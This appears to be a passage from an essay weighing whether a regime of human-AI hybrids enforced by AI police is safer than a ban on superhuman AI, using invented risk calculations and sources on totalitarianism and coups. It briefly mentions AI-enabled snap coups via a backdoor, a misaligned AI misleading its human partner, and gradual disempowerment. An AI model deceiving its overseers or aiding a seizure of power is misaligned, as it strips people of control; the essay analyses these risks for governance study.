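The first premise fits Buterin, who turned to merging because he opposed a world government and doubted that anything less could enforce a ban. It doesn't fit people who want an exocortex to think better, or who would rather help run the future than be looked after in it. The argument doesn't affect their reasons for merging, because it challenges only the claim that merging makes people safer.

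*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Joining a person to an AI is a local solution. The global solutions it lists include banning AGI, using the first superintelligent AI to stop all others, and having a network of AIs police one another. The objection is that if hybrids also need one of these global solutions, that solution might work just as well without hybrids.

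### How strong the police would have to be

The police need more or less power depending on how much faster pure AI grows than hybrids, though the second premise treats that power as all or nothing. In the growth model, if pure AI grows only slightly faster, police have years to catch the average defector, and national regulators who shared information might manage that. If it grows much faster, police have only weeks, and it is hard to imagine them succeeding without authority over most of the world's computers. Defenders of hybrids can therefore reply that partial enforcement is enough as long as hybrids are nearly as good as pure AI, though this reply gets weaker as AI improves.

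The reply also concerns only hybrids' share of the economy. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that people may invent something that will devastate civilisation unless governments get far better at preventing individuals from committing the most serious crimes and at settling the most dangerous conflicts between states. If pure AI is an invention of this kind, catching most defectors isn't enough. Suppose there were 1,000 attempts a year to run it, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervened. If police stopped 90% of them, 100 would go ahead, and the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63%. If police stopped 99%, ten would go ahead, and the chance would still be about 10%.

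So the second premise holds if pure AI is much better than hybrids, or if a few copies could do enormous harm. People who turn to merging for safety usually believe at least one of these.

### How the police could go wrong

Bostrom also imagines an extreme form of preventive policing, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger. Even a system kept on standby would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. He suggests, as one safeguard, a design that works only when several independent parties give permission.

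Inspectors enforcing a plain ban could concentrate on chips and data centres. Inspectors enforcing a hybrid law would also have to check whether people were paying attention, what they wanted and how often they overruled a machine, which is closer to the panopticon. A repressive government could use the resulting records of everyone's stated goals and refusals much as the Russian authorities use camera footage. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that they let a protest go ahead, identify the participants from the footage and arrest them days or weeks later.

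Someone might also seize the police force, which would be an obvious target because it would have to be stronger than every defector. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group could stage one with highly advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the developments that could concentrate power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent AI, perhaps through a backdoor an engineer planted, overthrows the existing authorities. Officials could also corrupt the police force slowly. *Narrow AI Nanny Reaching Strategic Advantage via Narrow AI*, a proposal to police AI with less capable AI, lists a mafia state and the private use of government AI among its dangers.

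Hybrid police have an advantage because every unit includes a person who can refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. It is harder to draw 10,000 officers into a plot than ten engineers. But this protection disappears if the officers approve whatever their AI proposes, or if the plotters control the AI in the officers' heads.

Dividing the force among several agencies or countries would also help, but only if no single coalition could disable every means of recovery (*Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, 2026). Three agencies that could each shut down a rebel unit would offer little protection if all three ran on the same company's servers.

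A strong police force might still never cause a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably points out that anyone who predicts that concentrated power will permanently disempower people has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

The economist Bryan Caplan offers such an explanation in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that totalitarian governments in the twentieth century softened mainly when new leaders, such as Khrushchev and Gorbachev, lost faith in the system, partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. A government could cut off contact with those countries, but then it fell behind them. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries to envy or fall behind.

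Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will arise within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate rose to 25% if the world came under one government and fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decline. He admitted these were guesses, and the 25% doesn't apply directly to AI police, because a treaty among many countries isn't a world government. But he worried that a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An agency that decided how every firm could use AI might reach even further.

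According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a lasting totalitarian state would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. Whoever captured a worldwide AI police force would have a good start on gaining that dominance and useful tools for eliminating those threats.

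The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't escape by moving elsewhere. A hybrid regime would have this problem even if every country stayed independent. Firms could run pure AI in any country where people could escape the policing, so the regime would have to close off those countries.

Merging could also make tyranny more durable. Caplan doubted that better surveillance would help totalitarian governments last, because they already kept control by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. But they couldn't find the secret sceptics who rose to the top, and he feared that brain scans might one day reveal them. Today's speech implants can't read private thoughts, but an exocortex that took part in its owner's thinking would have access to many of them. Anyone who could inspect it or change its software might be able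 to detect doubts or remove them. Caplan had a similar fear about life extension, since a ruler who never died would need no successor. Uploading could also remove the need for one.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that closed software seems especially dangerous in a device that reads people's minds, and he wants implants to be open source. Open code would let owners check what their implants did, but it wouldn't keep the police out, because inspectors measuring the human contribution would have a reason to demand access to the implants.

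### Why governments might accept hybrids but not a ban

The third premise is convincing as a claim about what a coalition could do. A coalition that can tell real hybrids from nominal ones can surely also do the easier job of detecting powerful models where the law allows none. But a coalition needs members, and defenders of hybrids reply that more states and firms would join one that let them keep using advanced AI.

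Suppose a country would gain 10 from pure AI, 8 from hybrids and 3 from the weaker AI that a ban would still allow. Breaking a hybrid treaty would gain it an extra 2, while breaking a ban would gain it an extra 7. If inspectors catch half of all violations, deterring cheating takes a penalty above 4 under the hybrid treaty and above 14 under the ban. This is a strong point in favour of hybrids, but it depends on detection being about equally good under both rules. If inspectors still catch half of ban violations but only one in ten violations of the hybrid treaty, the treaty's penalty has to exceed 20, and the ban is easier to enforce. With these numbers, the hybrid treaty keeps its advantage only if inspectors catch more than one in seven violations of it.

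Bostrom gives a reason to worry about even small temptations. He considers a technology that saves each user a fraction of their annual income but would devastate civilisation if half of humanity used it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might persuade that many people to use it.

Defenders also point out that hybrids would make better police than unaided people. Under a ban that allowed only weak AI, officers would be slow and poorly equipped against a defector who had secretly built a stronger one. But that defector would have to build it without help, because no lawful company would be developing superhuman AI. In a hybrid economy, companies would develop the parts a defector needs, improve them every year and distribute them widely.

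For example, if 1,000 firms each held a copy of a leading model and each had a 1% chance a year of having it stolen, about ten copies would leak every year. Three guarded laboratories, each with the same 1% chance, would together lose one about every 33 years. Hybrid firms could reduce the leaks by renting the AI from a few data centres, but a customer could still dismiss its staff and let the rented AI work alone. If the AI were an exocortex, renting it would also put part of people's minds on another company's computers.

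The remaining reply is that implants could create political support for enforcement. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that heavy investment in them could create a new group of companies, investors and governments with an incentive to argue that "AI that's fully separate from humans is the bad thing". A ban on superhuman AI has no comparable industry behind it, because it gives companies nothing to sell. A rich implant industry could help pass a law against standalone AI and defend it for decades against companies that wanted to run such systems.

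So far the implant industry is tiny. Some of its leaders also have an interest in pure AI, including Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI as well as Neuralink. A company that sells implants makes the same profit whether or not the customer's judgment affects anything, so it might campaign both for a ban on pure AI and for a test of human contribution that anyone with an implant could pass.

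### Comparing the risks

A calculation with invented numbers shows which of these considerations matter most. Suppose that the failure of either regime leads to a catastrophe 50% of the time. A ban that holds still carries a 5% risk. A hybrid regime that holds carries a 15% risk, because powerful AI is in use everywhere and the police may be dangerous themselves. If the ban has an even chance of holding, its total risk is

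0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5%

If the hybrid regime has a chance *h* of holding, its total risk is

*h* × 15% + (1 − *h*) × 50% = 50% − *h* × 35%

This is less than 27.5% only if *h* is greater than about 64%. A regime with an even chance of holding for 20 years has a 3.4% chance of failing each year, and one with a 64% chance of holding has a 2.2% chance. So the hybrid regime has to fail about a third less often than the ban, even though its inspectors have a harder job.

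| Change to the starting numbers | Chance of holding that the hybrid regime needs |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| The ban has a 30% chance of holding | 39% |
| The ban has an 80% chance of holding | Impossible |
| A working hybrid regime carries a 5% risk | 50% |
| A working hybrid regime carries a 25% risk | 90% |
| Both working regimes carry ten points more risk | 70% |
| Failure of the hybrid regime carries a 70% risk | 77% |
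| Failure of the ban carries a 70% risk | 36% |

The answer depends most on how likely the ban is to hold. A working ban removes 90% of the original risk and a working hybrid regime removes 70%, so the hybrid regime has to be about 1.3 times as likely to hold to be as safe as the ban. If the ban is more than 78% likely to hold, even a hybrid regime that never fails is more dangerous than the ban. If the ban has only a 10% chance of holding, the hybrid regime needs about a 13% chance. People who agree with Buterin that nobody could enforce a ban therefore have a reason to prefer even an unreliable hybrid regime, provided that the problems that make a ban unenforceable wouldn't make the hybrid regime equally hopeless.

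The last two rows depend on what would happen after a collapse. A failed hybrid regime could be worse than a failed ban because thousands of firms would already have strong AI that they could unbundle from humans. But the first defector to break a ban might face a world with no comparable AI to defend it, while hybrids would at least have capable tools.

The 50% figure is controversial. In Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the computer scientist David Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8% or 9% in 2024. Neither man was estimating the risk from a failed regime, but their views show how widely informed people disagree. If failure carried only a 9% risk and the other numbers stayed the same, a working hybrid regime, at 15%, would be worse than none. If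 all three risks shrank by the same proportion, the hybrid regime would still need a 64% chance of holding.

Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he thinks people tend to exaggerate such threats to humanity and underrate the value of doing nothing. His warning applies to both regimes, but more strongly to the one that has to monitor how people use their minds.

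The calculation counts only catastrophes. Someone could accept a somewhat higher risk to get the medicines and discoveries that hybrids might produce, but that would be an argument for hybrids based on their benefits rather than their safety.

The objection therefore doesn't rule out a safety case for hybrids, but the case then depends on the hybrid regime being clearly more durable than a ban. The best reason to expect this is that members would gain less by cheating, but they would also be harder to catch, which is the best reason to doubt it.

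### If pure AI were aligned

The objection also mentions waiting to release pure AI until researchers have aligned it. Suppose that the release then carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if they have succeeded and a 50% risk if they only think they have. The 10% allows for human misuse, since an AI that does exactly what its owner wants would be ideal for helping to stage a coup. Releasing it is safer than the ban in the example if the researchers' chance of success is above 56%. If the risk from a misaligned release is 90% instead of 50%, that chance has to be above 78%. Either regime could come first and give researchers time to improve their chances.

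Hybrids also need aligned AI, because a misaligned AI could mislead its human partner. The 15% risk in the calculation assumes that this would be uncommon. Joining a person to an AI improves safety most when the AI is safe only with someone correcting it. If the AI is less safe than that, the hybrid is also dangerous. If it is safer, the police are suppressing machines that would have been safe alone. Nobody knows how wide this middle range is, but the experiments in which people made an AI's decisions worse suggest that it may be narrow.

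Success at alignment would also solve the problem of hybrid police being too slow without pure AI, because they could use aligned AI to stop misaligned AI. But a society that trusted pure AI with its policing would have little safety reason to forbid it from running a shipping firm.

People could still lose influence over the economy and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this, since economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, even if every AI obeyed its owner. People might stay rich for a while but lose their say over what the economy produced.

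A law requiring real human contribution directly protects people against a slow loss of influence, because it keeps firms and governments dependent on them. A ban on superhuman AI would do the same if the AI that remained legal still needed human help. Aligned pure AI would not, unless its developers aligned it with the interests of people in general and not just with its owners' instructions. The case for hybrids over aligned AI is therefore stronger for preventing a slow loss of influence than for preventing a sudden catastrophe.

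The law would also face political pressure from the companies it is meant to restrain. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that replace people with AI to spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. Voters who still earned their living from work would have a motive to oppose these companies and some means of doing so. A hybrid regime would start with much weaker support if it began after most people had lost their jobs to AI.
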